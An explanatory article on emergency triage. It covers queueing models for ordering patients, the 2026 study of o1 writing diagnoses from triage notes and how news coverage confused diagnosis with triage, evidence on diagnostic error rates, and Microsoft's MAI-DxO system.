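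In Cobham's queue, crowding raises both the harm and the benefit of moving a patient up. The benefit rises because a missed patient waits much longer. The harm threshold for a single patient seems to conflict with this because it rises with crowding, but that calculation held the benefit fixed. Suppose the selective tool also flagged another tenth of all patients, 3% of whom are in danger. At 90% load, the average wait of patients in danger would fall from 35.1 to 34.4 minutes. At 50% load, it would rise from 9.7 to 10.0 minutes.

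Yilmaz's 2022 University of Chicago dissertation, *Machine Learning for Queue Prioritization*, studied the same choice for a model that estimates the probability that each customer is important. Developers often choose the cut-off from the model's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against specificity, without considering the queue. Yilmaz found that the cut-off with the lowest waiting cost gives up some specificity for a larger gain in sensitivity.

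These results assume that the last hour of a patient's wait does the same harm as the first. With the cautious tool at 90% load, unflagged patients wait nearly five hours on average. If each extra hour does more harm than the one before, or if patients give up and leave, flagging 60% of patients looks worse.

### Urgency and treatment time

When some patients take longer to treat than others, ranking them by urgency alone no longer gives the best order. Suppose waiting does 5 units of harm per minute to one patient, who needs 12 minutes with the doctor, and 3 units per minute to another, who needs 6 minutes. If the more urgent patient goes first, the other waits 12 minutes and suffers 36 units of harm. If the quicker patient goes first, the more urgent one waits 6 minutes and suffers 30 units, so the quicker patient should go first.

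The same comparison works for any pair, so the doctor should first see the patient with the larger waiting cost per minute of treatment needed. Queueing theorists call this the c-mu rule, where c is the waiting cost and mu (μ) is the service rate, or how many such patients the doctor could treat in a given time. Here the rates are 5 and 10 patients an hour, so cμ is 25 for the more urgent patient and 30 for the quicker one. Technion uses the same costs and rates, but measures the rates in customers per minute.

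If everyone needs 15 minutes, the rule ranks patients by how much waiting harms them. If waiting is 50 times as harmful for a patient in danger as for another patient, the patient in danger goes first unless their treatment would take more than 50 times as long. Treatment time therefore matters mostly when patients are about equally urgent.

*Complexity-Based Triage*, by Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, argues that emergency departments should sort patients by complexity as well as urgency. An earlier manuscript of the work, *A New Triage System for Emergency Departments*, calls patients simple if they need one visit from the doctor and complex if they need more. It traces the idea to First World War advice that one urgent but lengthy case may have to wait while doctors treat a dozen quicker cases that are almost as urgent.

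Among patients for whom waiting is equally harmful, the c-mu rule puts those who need less of the doctor's time first. The resource count in the Emergency Severity Index does the opposite, putting stable patients who need more resources ahead of those who need fewer. Separate fast-track areas reduce this conflict. The number of tests is also a poor guide to the doctor's time, according to the manuscript.

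Using models and simulations based on hospital data, the researchers found that sorting by complexity reduced both the risk of adverse events and the average length of stay. The gains were largest in departments where:

- doctors or examination rooms were heavily used
- complex patients took much longer to treat than simple ones
- the two groups were about equal in size.

Sorting by complexity still helped when triage misjudged up to 25% of patients. Nobody tested the system on real patients in this work, so it is unclear whether a hospital would see the same gains.

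### When sorting costs time

The examples so far assume that sorting takes none of the doctor's time. Sun, Argon and Ziya drop that assumption in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (2022). In their model, one person both sorts and treats patients, like a doctor who reads the records of waiting patients before choosing the next one. They accept nurse triage on arrival as "undisputably necessary".

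At 90% load, with 15-minute treatments, a new patient arrives every 16 minutes and 40 seconds on average. If the doctor spent two minutes checking each patient before treatment, each would take 17 minutes. Patients would then arrive faster than the doctor could see them, and the queue would keep growing.

Sun and colleagues found that checking everyone works better than checking nobody only when the load is moderate. In a quiet department no one waits long, and in a very busy one the checks make all the waits longer. Checking also helps only if it is quick, if the two types of patient differ greatly in importance, and if neither type is very rare. It often works better for the doctor to check patients only when enough unsorted ones are waiting.

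They also derive a limit on how long a useful check can take. Suppose 10% of patients are in danger, waiting is weighted 50 for them and 1 for everyone else, and treatment averages 15 minutes for both groups. A perfect check is then never worthwhile if it takes more than about 11 minutes. If the check misclassifies a tenth of each group, the limit falls to about 9 minutes. Software that sorts patients without using the doctor's time avoids this problem, but it can still put them in the wrong order.

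### Ranking patients under uncertainty

The c-mu rule requires each patient's type, which nobody knows at triage. In *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, Van der Zee and Theil (1961) proposed a "mixed" group for customers who can't be classified with certainty. A customer joins it when the probability of belonging to the first group falls within a range that depends on arrival rates and treatment times.

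Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, found that adding priority classes lowers the waiting cost in queues with two types of customer. Serving whoever is most likely to be the important type, without using classes, lowers it more than any fixed number of classes does. This suggests that a department that sorts patients into five levels doesn't use everything it knows about them.

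The result assumes that each further minute of waiting does equal harm. When Argon and Ziya simulated harm that rises with the square of the wait, serving patients in order of probability alone did poorly, because those with low probabilities can wait a very long time. An extension of the generalised c-mu rule did well. That rule uses the harm that the next minute of waiting would do, which depends on how long the patient has already waited.

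For example, suppose that the harm to each patient is a weight multiplied by the square of the wait in minutes, and that all treatments take equally long. Waiting one more minute then adds harm of roughly twice the weight multiplied by the wait so far. This is 200 for a patient with a weight of 5 who has waited 20 minutes, and 240 for a patient with a weight of 1 who has waited 120 minutes, so the second patient should go first. The maximum waits in the Manchester system also stop less urgent patients from waiting indefinitely, though less precisely.

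Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, studied queues in which a model predicts each job's type. They worked on content moderation, where human reviewers check online posts and some posts do more harm the longer they stay up. They proved that treating the prediction as true gives a worse order than necessary. A better method averages the harm from waiting across all the types a job might be, weighted by how often jobs with that prediction turn out to be each type.

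In an invented medical example, a model labels some patients "muscle strain" and others "pneumonia". The harm from waiting is scored as 1 for a strain, 3 for pneumonia and 50 for a heart attack. If every label were correct, the pneumonia patients should go first. But 8% of the patients labelled "muscle strain" are having a heart attack, compared with 1% of those labelled "pneumonia", and the other labels are all correct. The average harm from waiting is then 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 1 = 4.92 for the strain group and 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.47 for the pneumonia group. The strain group should therefore go first, even though 92% of its patients have only a strain.

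Lee and colleagues proved that their weighted rule comes close to the lowest possible waiting cost when the queue is very busy. In a simulated queue with ten types of job, the rule had a lower waiting cost than the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning method, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. They also argue that models with the same predictive performance can produce very different queues, and recommend choosing the model whose queue has the lowest waiting cost.

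### Training a model on the queue

Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem (2026), in *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, asked whether a model used only to order a queue should predict a diagnosis at all. They compared two ways of sorting patients by chest X-ray. In the diagnosis-first method, the model predicts the type of illness, and each type has a fixed queue. In the direct-to-queue method, the model assigns the queue straight from the image and is trained to minimise the total waiting cost.

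In their mathematical analysis, the two methods do equally well only when the model predicts the type perfectly. Otherwise, the direct method has a lower waiting cost. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), an article from the business school where the research began, quotes Van Mieghem as saying that what matters is "the cost of making the wrong patient wait too long".

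The researchers then tested both methods on 112,120 anonymised chest X-rays. With help from clinicians, they ranked the urgency of 13 lung conditions and of visual features in the images. The researchers used each method to train MobileNet, an image classifier, to sort the X-rays into critical, urgent, important and routine queues. Total waiting costs were more than 30% lower with the direct method.

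One likely reason is that the two kinds of training penalise different mistakes. A model trained to name the illness is penalised for confusing two conditions that belong in the same queue, though that mistake delays nobody. Training based on the harm caused by waiting can leave out such distinctions and focus on those that change the order in which patients are seen.

The test was a simulation on stored X-rays, with waiting costs that the researchers chose, and different costs could change the 30%. That figure is a reduction in waiting cost, not in waiting time. If every case takes equally long, reordering the queue can't change the average wait, and it lowers the waiting cost by shifting delay to less urgent patients. An emergency department also has to triage most patients before they have had an X-ray.

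Other researchers had already trained a model to predict priority instead of disease. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the researchers' system used the written reports on chest X-rays to label each image critical, urgent, non-urgent or normal, and a second model then learned to predict that label from the image alone.

### Would a full set of probabilities do as well?

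The diagnosis-first method in this comparison commits to one type of illness for each patient and discards much of what the model has estimated. A defender of diagnosis could object that we could order patients just as well with a model that gave the probability of every condition. We would multiply each probability by the harm of waiting with that condition, add up the results and rank patients by the total.

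The objection is right in principle. If treatments take equally long and each minute of waiting does a given patient the same harm, that ranking gives the lowest expected harm from waiting of any order based on the same probabilities. Argon and Ziya's result for two types is a special case, and the weighted rule from Lee and colleagues applies the same idea to predicted labels. The 30% saving is therefore evidence against committing to a single diagnosis before ordering the queue, but it doesn't measure how a direct model would compare with one that kept all the probabilities.

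However, the model's probabilities for dangerous conditions have to be accurate even when they are small. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of a heart attack and otherwise has a muscle strain. With the waiting costs used above, the patient's expected cost is 3.45 per minute. If the model puts the chance of a heart attack at 1%, the expected cost falls to 1.49 and the patient may drop far down the queue. Muscle strain is still the model's top diagnosis, so a test that scores only the top diagnosis would not detect the mistake.

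The list of conditions also has to capture severity. Suppose one in ten patients with pneumonia is dangerously short of oxygen and has a waiting cost of 30, while the rest have a waiting cost of 1. A system that ranked patients by diagnosis alone would use the average, 3.9, and place all of them behind a patient with a waiting cost of 5, including those who should go well ahead. Even perfect diagnosis would not prevent this. Singh and colleagues' finding that the two methods perform equally well when prediction is perfect therefore holds only if a patient's type determines their waiting cost. A diagnostic model could list severe and mild pneumonia separately, but its categories would then partly describe urgency.

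A set of probabilities is easier to update than a direct model. If clinicians revise their estimate of how harmful waiting is for a condition, they can recalculate the order immediately, whereas a model trained on the old estimates may need retraining.

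## What did the 2026 study of AI diagnosis at triage measure?

The researchers measured how often a list of up to five diagnoses, based on the notes available at triage, included the condition the patient turned out to have. They didn't ask the AI model or the doctors which patient should be seen first.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, large language models (programs that generate text) that work through a problem in steps before answering. Five experiments used written cases, many of them teaching material. The sixth used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and it received most of the news coverage when *Science* published the paper on 30 April 2026.

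### How the emergency experiment worked

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period, all of whom had come to the emergency department and been admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The preprint has results for 79 of these patients and the *Science* paper for 76.

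The researchers took notes from three stages of each patient's care. The triage notes gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival and first vital signs, along with the nurse's written note, a presumptive diagnosis and the priority level. The model therefore received the nurse's triage decision. The notes from the emergency doctor's evaluation included test results and the doctor's reasoning. The admitting team's notes included its assessment and plan.

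Two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine each wrote a differential diagnosis from every set of notes. The researchers used software to reduce each answer to a plain ranked list of at most five conditions, to hide who had written it. An emergency physician on the team checked 100 of these lists against the originals and found one error.

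Two other internal medicine attendings then graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the right diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. According to the preprint, the same two doctors had earlier decided each patient's final diagnosis after reading the full record, including follow-up visits. When asked whether each list came from a person or a model, one doctor answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

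A diagnosis earns the same score wherever it appears on the list. In one of the preprint's teaching cases, the patient had a rare bacterial infection, which the model listed third, after anthrax and tularaemia. The graders gave the list a 5.

### The scores

| Notes available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
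| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

With the triage notes, o1 succeeded for nine more patients than the better physician did. By the time of admission, its lead had fallen to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

The two graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, which the researchers call moderate. The graders must have agreed about success at least 54% of the time, and probably more often, because only a disagreement across the line between 3 and 4 affected whether a list counted as a success. They settled their differences by discussion, but a lead of nine patients still depends on many close judgments about whether a listed condition was near enough to the true one.

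### A separate test of dangerous diagnoses

The researchers also measured what share of cannot-miss diagnoses an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, named when given only the information available at triage. This measure is closer to what emergency doctors worry about. The test used a separate set of 18 virtual patient cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme. An earlier study had listed the cannot-miss diagnoses for these cases, and three internal medicine physicians had checked the list.

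The model included a median of 92% of the dangerous possibilities. The lower quartile was 62%, so in about a quarter of cases it left out more than a third of them. Its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (doctors still in specialist training).

On the same teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect mark for documenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 written answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. It had no detectable lead in naming dangerous conditions. Eighteen cases are too few to show that the model and the doctors were equal, because a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

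### How diagnosis became triage in the headlines

Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They write that emergency decisions often centre on "triage, disposition, and immediate management and not diagnostic accuracy".

Many news reports confused diagnosis at the triage stage with triage itself. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* said the model had proved it could conduct real-world triage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Delivers More Accurate ER Diagnoses Than Doctors, Harvard Study Finds* credited o1 with "more accurate triage decisions" than doctors in some scenarios. But neither the model nor the physicians made any triage decisions. The researchers used "initial ER triage" as the name of a stage, so "67% at triage" refers to diagnoses based on the notes staff wrote at that stage.

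Other outlets described the result as one about diagnosis but were unclear about who the model was compared with. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared the model's 67% with 55% "for physicians", but the 55% was the score of the better of two physicians. Fortune (2026) ran a headline about AI out-diagnosing physicians in the emergency room, although its article correctly identified the two as internal medicine attendings.

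Kristen Panthagani, a doctor completing her training in emergency medicine, reports that after her criticism, NPR changed its headline and issued a correction, and TechCrunch changed its headline and added some of her comments.

Critics of the coverage made mistakes too. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, reprints a letter to *Science* that objects to how people have interpreted the study. The letter says o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first 67.1% of the time, but that is how often the correct diagnosis appeared in any of the five places on o1's list.

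### Panthagani's objections

The day after the paper appeared, Panthagani published three objections to the claim that AI had beaten emergency doctors.

No emergency doctors took part in the study. They have far more practice than internists at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. Panthagani points out that the two internists did worse than o1 at the stages where emergency doctors usually take the lead, but caught up at admission, where internists diagnose patients every day.

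The gap may have narrowed for other reasons. Peter Brodeur, interviewed in DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), says that the model and the physicians converged as more information became available. The later notes also contained other doctors' conclusions, so by the time of admission the task was partly to read a diagnosis that someone had already written down. Testing emergency doctors on the same triage notes would have helped to separate these explanations. Without that test, nobody knows whether emergency doctors would have scored above or below 67%.

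Panthagani also objects that the purpose of emergency triage is not to guess the final diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses that favors dangerous conditions scores lower whenever the true cause is common and harmless. This probably mattered less in the Boston sample than it would among all the patients in a waiting room, because everyone in the sample was ill enough to be admitted to the hospital, and few are likely to have had heartburn or a strained muscle.

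She proposes a different measure, the miss rate for deadly diagnoses. This is the share of patients with a deadly condition whose list leaves it out. In an invented example, 10 of 76 patients have a deadly condition:

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lists, 10 patients with a deadly condition | 6 | 9 |
| Correct lists, 66 other patients | 45 | 33 |
| Correct lists, all 76 patients | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) |
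| Miss rate for deadly diagnoses | 40% | 10% |

Tool X does better on the study's measure and Tool Y on Panthagani's. The totals match those of o1 and the better physician at triage, but the split between deadly and other conditions is made up. The paper doesn't break down its emergency results by how dangerous the conditions were, so the real split could equally well favour o1.

The cannot-miss result from the teaching cases counts the dangers that a careful doctor would consider, whether or not the patient has any of them. It can't be used as a miss rate, which counts only conditions that patients really have.

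Measuring how often a tool misses deadly conditions would require a much larger study. If 10 patients had deadly conditions, a tool that misses one in ten would still have a 35% chance of catching all of them. The study would also need to count false alarms, because a tool could name the same five deadly conditions for everyone with chest pain and rarely miss one.

Panthagani also objects that the model relied on the emergency team's work. It didn't interview or examine anyone, choose tests or decide who should be seen first. The comparison with the two physicians was still fair in this respect, since they had the same notes and didn't see the patients either. But she objects to the claim that o1 outperformed doctors at emergency room tasks, because neither o1 nor the two physicians performed most of those tasks.

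### The case for a second opinion

The researchers make a narrower claim than the headlines did. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the study confirms the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data as well as on tidy written cases. He calls the model "a second set of eyes" and says its most obvious use is to flag when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction, before the error does harm.

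Panthagani's point about deadly conditions applies less when the tool gives a second opinion. A doctor who has already considered the dangerous possibilities may benefit from a tool that suggests the most likely diagnosis. A second opinion also concerns one patient at a time, so it makes sense to test diagnostic accuracy.

Several outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* were favourable. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, said the systems were starting to look like useful second-opinion tools, particularly for avoiding missed diagnoses. Harrison edits a journal with the study's senior authors. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a health model on British and European data, called the evaluation method exemplary. He thought an AI second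 opinion at triage could be valuable, but only after trials in real care had shown a benefit.

Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the paper excellent but its press release too optimistic. The release said the method had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", but the task was to write a list of possible diagnoses as a second opinion.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the researchers had not analysed which kinds of patients the model misdiagnosed. The 25 patients it got wrong at triage might have been disproportionately old, unable to speak English, or ill in unusual ways. Any of these patterns would matter if the model were used for a second opinion, because a tool that fails on the same patients as the doctor adds little.

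Nobody in the emergency experiment used the model's advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that a second opinion changes what doctors do. The paper does compare doctors with and without AI help on written cases about managing patients. Physicians with ordinary reference material had a median score of 34%, physicians who could also consult GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suspects that the doctors were deferring to the software, but the scores could be the same if they had judged its suggestions and found most of them sound. On the same cases, o1-preview alone scored 89%, but the researchers didn't test doctors working with it. Brodeur told DHI that trials of doctors working with AI should come next, and that the team was in no way claiming that AI was ready to replace physicians.

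### Why the scores can't order a queue

One patient with a bleeding stomach ulcer may be losing blood slowly and feel well, while another is close to collapse. A model that lists a bleeding ulcer for both scores 5 each time, whether or not it can identify which patient is in danger. It could therefore be right about all 76 patients in Boston and still give no indication of whom to treat first.

The patients were also a random sample from two weeks, not a queue, and most of them were probably never in the waiting room together. The researchers could have asked the model to assign each patient a priority level, but they would have had to remove the nurse's level from the notes first.

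The experiment included only patients the hospital had admitted, so it can't show how the model would perform on people who go home. They make up most of the patients at the less urgent levels, as the admission rates in Bonn illustrate. A tool that flagged all of them as possibly having something serious would fill the top of the queue with false alarms, but testing it on admitted patients would barely reveal the problem.

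The sample probably also lacks some of the most urgent cases. It covers only general medicine and medical intensive care, so it would normally leave out patients who went straight to surgery with a torn aorta or died in the emergency department.

Finally, every miss counts equally in the score, whether the omitted condition is a heart attack or a mild infection. Correcting for this by combining each listed condition with the harm of waiting would require probabilities, but the graded lists contained only names. The researchers did test o1-preview's probability estimates on five primary care cases, where it did slightly better than GPT-4 overall and was less erratic than clinicians. According to allenlimd, however, the models and the clinicians all overestimated the likelihood of uncommon conditions. In triage, such overestimates would raise patients' priority needlessly, and would change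 the order of the queue if they were larger for some complaints than for others.

OpenAI has long since replaced o1, and the *Science* paper notes that newer models, such as o3, had already replaced the preview version. Current systems would very likely score higher on the same notes. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a newer Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but that was also a test of diagnosis. A stronger model may well be better at prioritizing patients too, but researchers can find out only by asking it to prioritize them and checking the result against a standard for urgency.

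## When is diagnostic accuracy the right test for a tool used on arrival?

Diagnostic accuracy is the right test when recognising a condition is enough to decide how soon the patient needs care. A few conditions come close to this because their treatment works far better if it starts early, so a tool that recognises one of them on arrival in effect sets the patient's priority.

This is the strongest argument for judging tools used on arrival by their diagnostic accuracy. It holds only when the illness determines how much harm waiting will do, as it very nearly does for a completely blocked heart artery.

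### Heart attack, stroke and sepsis

When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor reads the early electrocardiogram immediately, often before meeting the patient. If it shows ST elevation, a pattern that suggests a clot has completely blocked an artery supplying the heart, the doctor calls the team that reopens arteries with a catheter. The patient, who may have been one of several people at level 2 before the tracing, then leaves the queue. American guidelines allow 90 minutes from the patient's first contact with medical staff to the opening of the artery.

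The standard criteria for ST elevation miss many blocked arteries, so a more accurate ECG reader could change which patients staff take out of the queue. In *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence-powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion myocardial infarction*, Herman, Meyers, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested an AI reader on 2,222 patients, about a fifth of whom had a blocked artery. The model detected 81% of the blockages with a specificity of 94%, compared with 33% and 98% for the standard criteria and 73% and 96% for expert readers.

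Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blocked artery. At those rates, the model would find 32 of them and raise 60 false alarms, while the standard criteria would find 13 and raise 22. The model would therefore raise 38 more false alarms to find 19 more patients, or two for each extra patient found. That is worthwhile if finding a blocked artery early does more than twice as much good as a false alarm does harm. The real number of false alarms could be higher or lower, because doctors already suspected a heart problem in the patients Herman and colleagues studied. The model also can't help anyone who never has a tracing.

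To check for stroke, the nurse looks for a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech, and asks when the patient was last well. If a stroke seems possible, the nurse alerts the stroke team, and the patient goes for a brain scan. Doctors need the scan because a stroke can come from a clot or from a bleed, and the drug that dissolves a clot makes a bleed worse. They usually give the drug only within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. In some patients, they can also use a catheter to remove a clot from a large artery, in selected cases up to 24 hours after the symptoms began.

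The nurse doesn't have to tell a clot from a bleed, since both patients need the same scan equally soon. "Possible stroke" is a specific enough diagnosis to set the priority, but the nurse also needs to know when the symptoms began. A patient whose symptoms began four hours ago has half an hour left to receive the clot-dissolving drug, while one whose symptoms began an hour ago has three and a half hours. A tool could diagnose both strokes correctly without indicating which patient has less time.

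Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, fits the argument less well. No single test confirms it. The nurse may notice fever, fast breathing, confusion or low blood pressure, and the doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate level, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and, if necessary, drugs to raise the blood pressure. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour if the patient is in shock (dangerously low blood pressure with poor blood flow to the organs) or very probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have up to three hours to look for another explanation.

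So the time limit for sepsis depends on how ill the patient is and how sure the doctor is of the diagnosis. A sepsis detector that gave only a yes or no would leave out some of the information needed to set the patient's priority. Its accuracy is also harder to establish than that of a heart attack detector, because researchers can check for a blocked artery on an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries), but experts can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis.

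### How often emergency departments miss a diagnosis

Better detection on arrival is worth more if emergency departments now miss many of these conditions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned Johns Hopkins University to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian and colleagues, 2022), estimated that of all emergency patients, 5.7% (about 1 in 18) receive an incorrect diagnosis, 2.0% suffer some harm as a result, and 0.3% die or are permanently disabled as a result. Across 130 million American visits a year, that would mean 7.4 million errors and about 250,000 deaths.

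The review also found that fifteen conditions accounted for 68% of the serious harm, with stroke first, heart attack second and sepsis tied for sixth. Doctors missed only 1.5% of heart attacks but 56% of spinal abscesses. They missed 17% of strokes on average, but 4% when the patient had weakness and 40% when the patient was dizzy. A tool that detected stroke only in patients with weakness would therefore add little, whereas one that detected it in dizzy patients, without flagging everyone who was dizzy, could give higher priority to stroke patients who now wait.

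Nine organisations of emergency physicians objected to the review in the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). Their first objection was that emergency care is "less about arriving at the final diagnosis" than about finding and treating threats to life. A doctor who rules out the dangerous causes of chest pain may send the patient home with a diagnosis of "chest pain". If another doctor later finds the cause, the first did not necessarily make an error.

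The organisations also object to how the 5.7% was calculated, as a weighted average from two hospitals. A 2006 study in the Canary Islands found an error rate of 4.1% among patients who came back unexpectedly. A Swiss study found that 12.3% of admitted patients had a final diagnosis that differed from the emergency department's. The Swiss researchers called these discrepancies, not errors, and the later diagnosis may not have been apparent to anyone at admission. Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none, so the organisations argue that neither result applies to American departments.

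The estimate of deaths rests on even less evidence, a single death in one Canadian study. According to *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), in the American College of Emergency Physicians' magazine ACEP Now, the statistical uncertainty around that death runs from 0.005% to 1.1% of patients, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The reviewers considered this range "implausibly wide" and published a narrower one of their own, 0.1% to 0.4%. Those who objected included Kristen Panthagani, who later criticised the coverage of the Boston study, and one of the review's own technical experts, who wanted the national extrapolation removed.

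The report also had critics outside emergency medicine. Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic error since 2005, told ACEP Now that such errors are a significant problem but that estimates from flawed data make the public trust researchers less. Mark Graber, who also specializes in diagnostic error and peer-reviewed the report, thought the team had been honest about which studies it used and how.

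Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied that the estimated error rates resemble those in hospital wards and primary care, and that a rate of only 5.7% in such difficult conditions is a credit to emergency physicians. The team also defended the death rate by pointing to two other studies with rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, according to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. They added that at a rate of 0.2%, diagnostic error would account for 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency visits, which is within the range that autopsy studies find. Panthagani answered that she had already addressed the other studies.

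The national totals are too uncertain to rely on. The differences between diseases and between symptoms are more useful here, because they come from a much larger body of mostly American research.

A later study by Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, gives a firmer figure for a narrower question. It examined 302,837 emergency admissions of Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public insurance programme. All had one of ten dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke, a clot in the lungs and a torn aorta. An emergency department had seen and sent home 4.5% of these patients in the previous nine days. Some of those visits must have been for unrelated problems, so the researchers subtracted the 1.2% of similar people who had been sent home from an emergency department in the nine days before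 a random date. This left 3.2% after rounding.

The miss rate was 2.1% for bleeding within the brain, 4.0% for clots in the lungs, 10.9% for meningitis and 15.6% for spinal abscess. The rate also depends on how far back one looks, rising to 5.3% over 30 days. Earlier studies of heart attacks and lung clots had treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable, because finding the last few cases means testing many healthy people. Lin and colleagues note that efforts to catch more spinal abscesses have led to more tests without better diagnosis.

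The 3.2% from Lin and colleagues is a share of patients who had a dangerous condition, while the AHRQ review's 5.7% is a share of all emergency department patients, so the first figure doesn't correct the second. The 3.2% is much closer to the measure Panthagani proposed, the miss rate for deadly diagnoses, although it leaves out patients who died at home before they could be admitted.

Patients who were sent home before being admitted had slightly higher mortality overall within 30 days of admission than those who were not (15.7% against 14.9%). Among patients with bleeding around the brain, those sent home first had lower mortality (25% against 36%). The most likely explanation is that these patients had smaller bleeds, which are harder to detect and less often fatal.

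Most of these errors happened after triage, when a doctor had usually seen the patient and perhaps had test results. Lin and colleagues also count a patient as correctly diagnosed if the hospital admitted them on the first visit, even if they had a stroke and spent four hours in the waiting room. The figures are good evidence that emergency doctors could use help with diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that triage nurses could.

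Researchers have also begun to distinguish disagreement from error, as the emergency physicians had urged. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study at a Swiss hospital, measures only whether the two diagnoses differ, because that is easier to establish than whether someone made a mistake. Scoring an AI tool against the discharge diagnosis requires the same caution, because the discharge team had days of further evidence. A tool that disagrees with the discharge diagnosis may still have been right about what to do in the first hour.

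### A system that asks questions and orders tests

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has the best recent results on emergency diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how it directs a simulated panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which examinations and tests to order. This is closer to a doctor's work than the Boston experiment, in which the o1 model read other people's notes.

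*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. The researchers used simulated cases in which the system or a physician asks for information, receives it, and revises the working diagnosis until ready to commit to one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
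| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row matters more here because journals publish complex cases for being unusual, and a system that excels at them might have been poor at ordinary ones. MAI-DxO did almost as well on the emergency set, where it led the physicians by 33 percentage points.

The physicians were generalists working alone, without the specialists they could consult in a hospital. Still, a lead of 33 points is large, and there is no good reason to doubt that the system is better than a lone generalist at this task. A version tuned to save money still reached 81% on the complex cases, with estimated test costs less than half those of the systems it was compared with, so it wasn't succeeding simply by ordering every test.

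However, the task MAI-DxO was tested on begins after triage. By the time it gives a diagnosis, it may have requested a full history, blood tests and a scan. With real patients, staff have to take the blood and run the scanner, and they use triage to decide which patients to see first. The 80% measures how accurately the system diagnoses patients once they reach the front of the queue, and would be the same whether they had waited five minutes or five hours.

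Unlike tests, questions can be answered in the waiting room. A system that interviewed everyone after triage might discover that the woman's headache had become the worst pain of her life within seconds, and a nurse could then move her up the queue. This would be a new use, and an evaluation would have to check how often the interview changed a patient's priority and whether the change was right.

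Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied the records for Brodeur and colleagues' study. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but its results will be relevant to triage only if the researchers also ask which patients should have been seen first.

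### How the FDA separates triage from diagnosis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats image-reading software that ranks patients by urgency as a different product from image-reading software that diagnoses them. It classifies the software by what it is meant to do, so the same algorithm could fall into different categories depending on what it shows the user.

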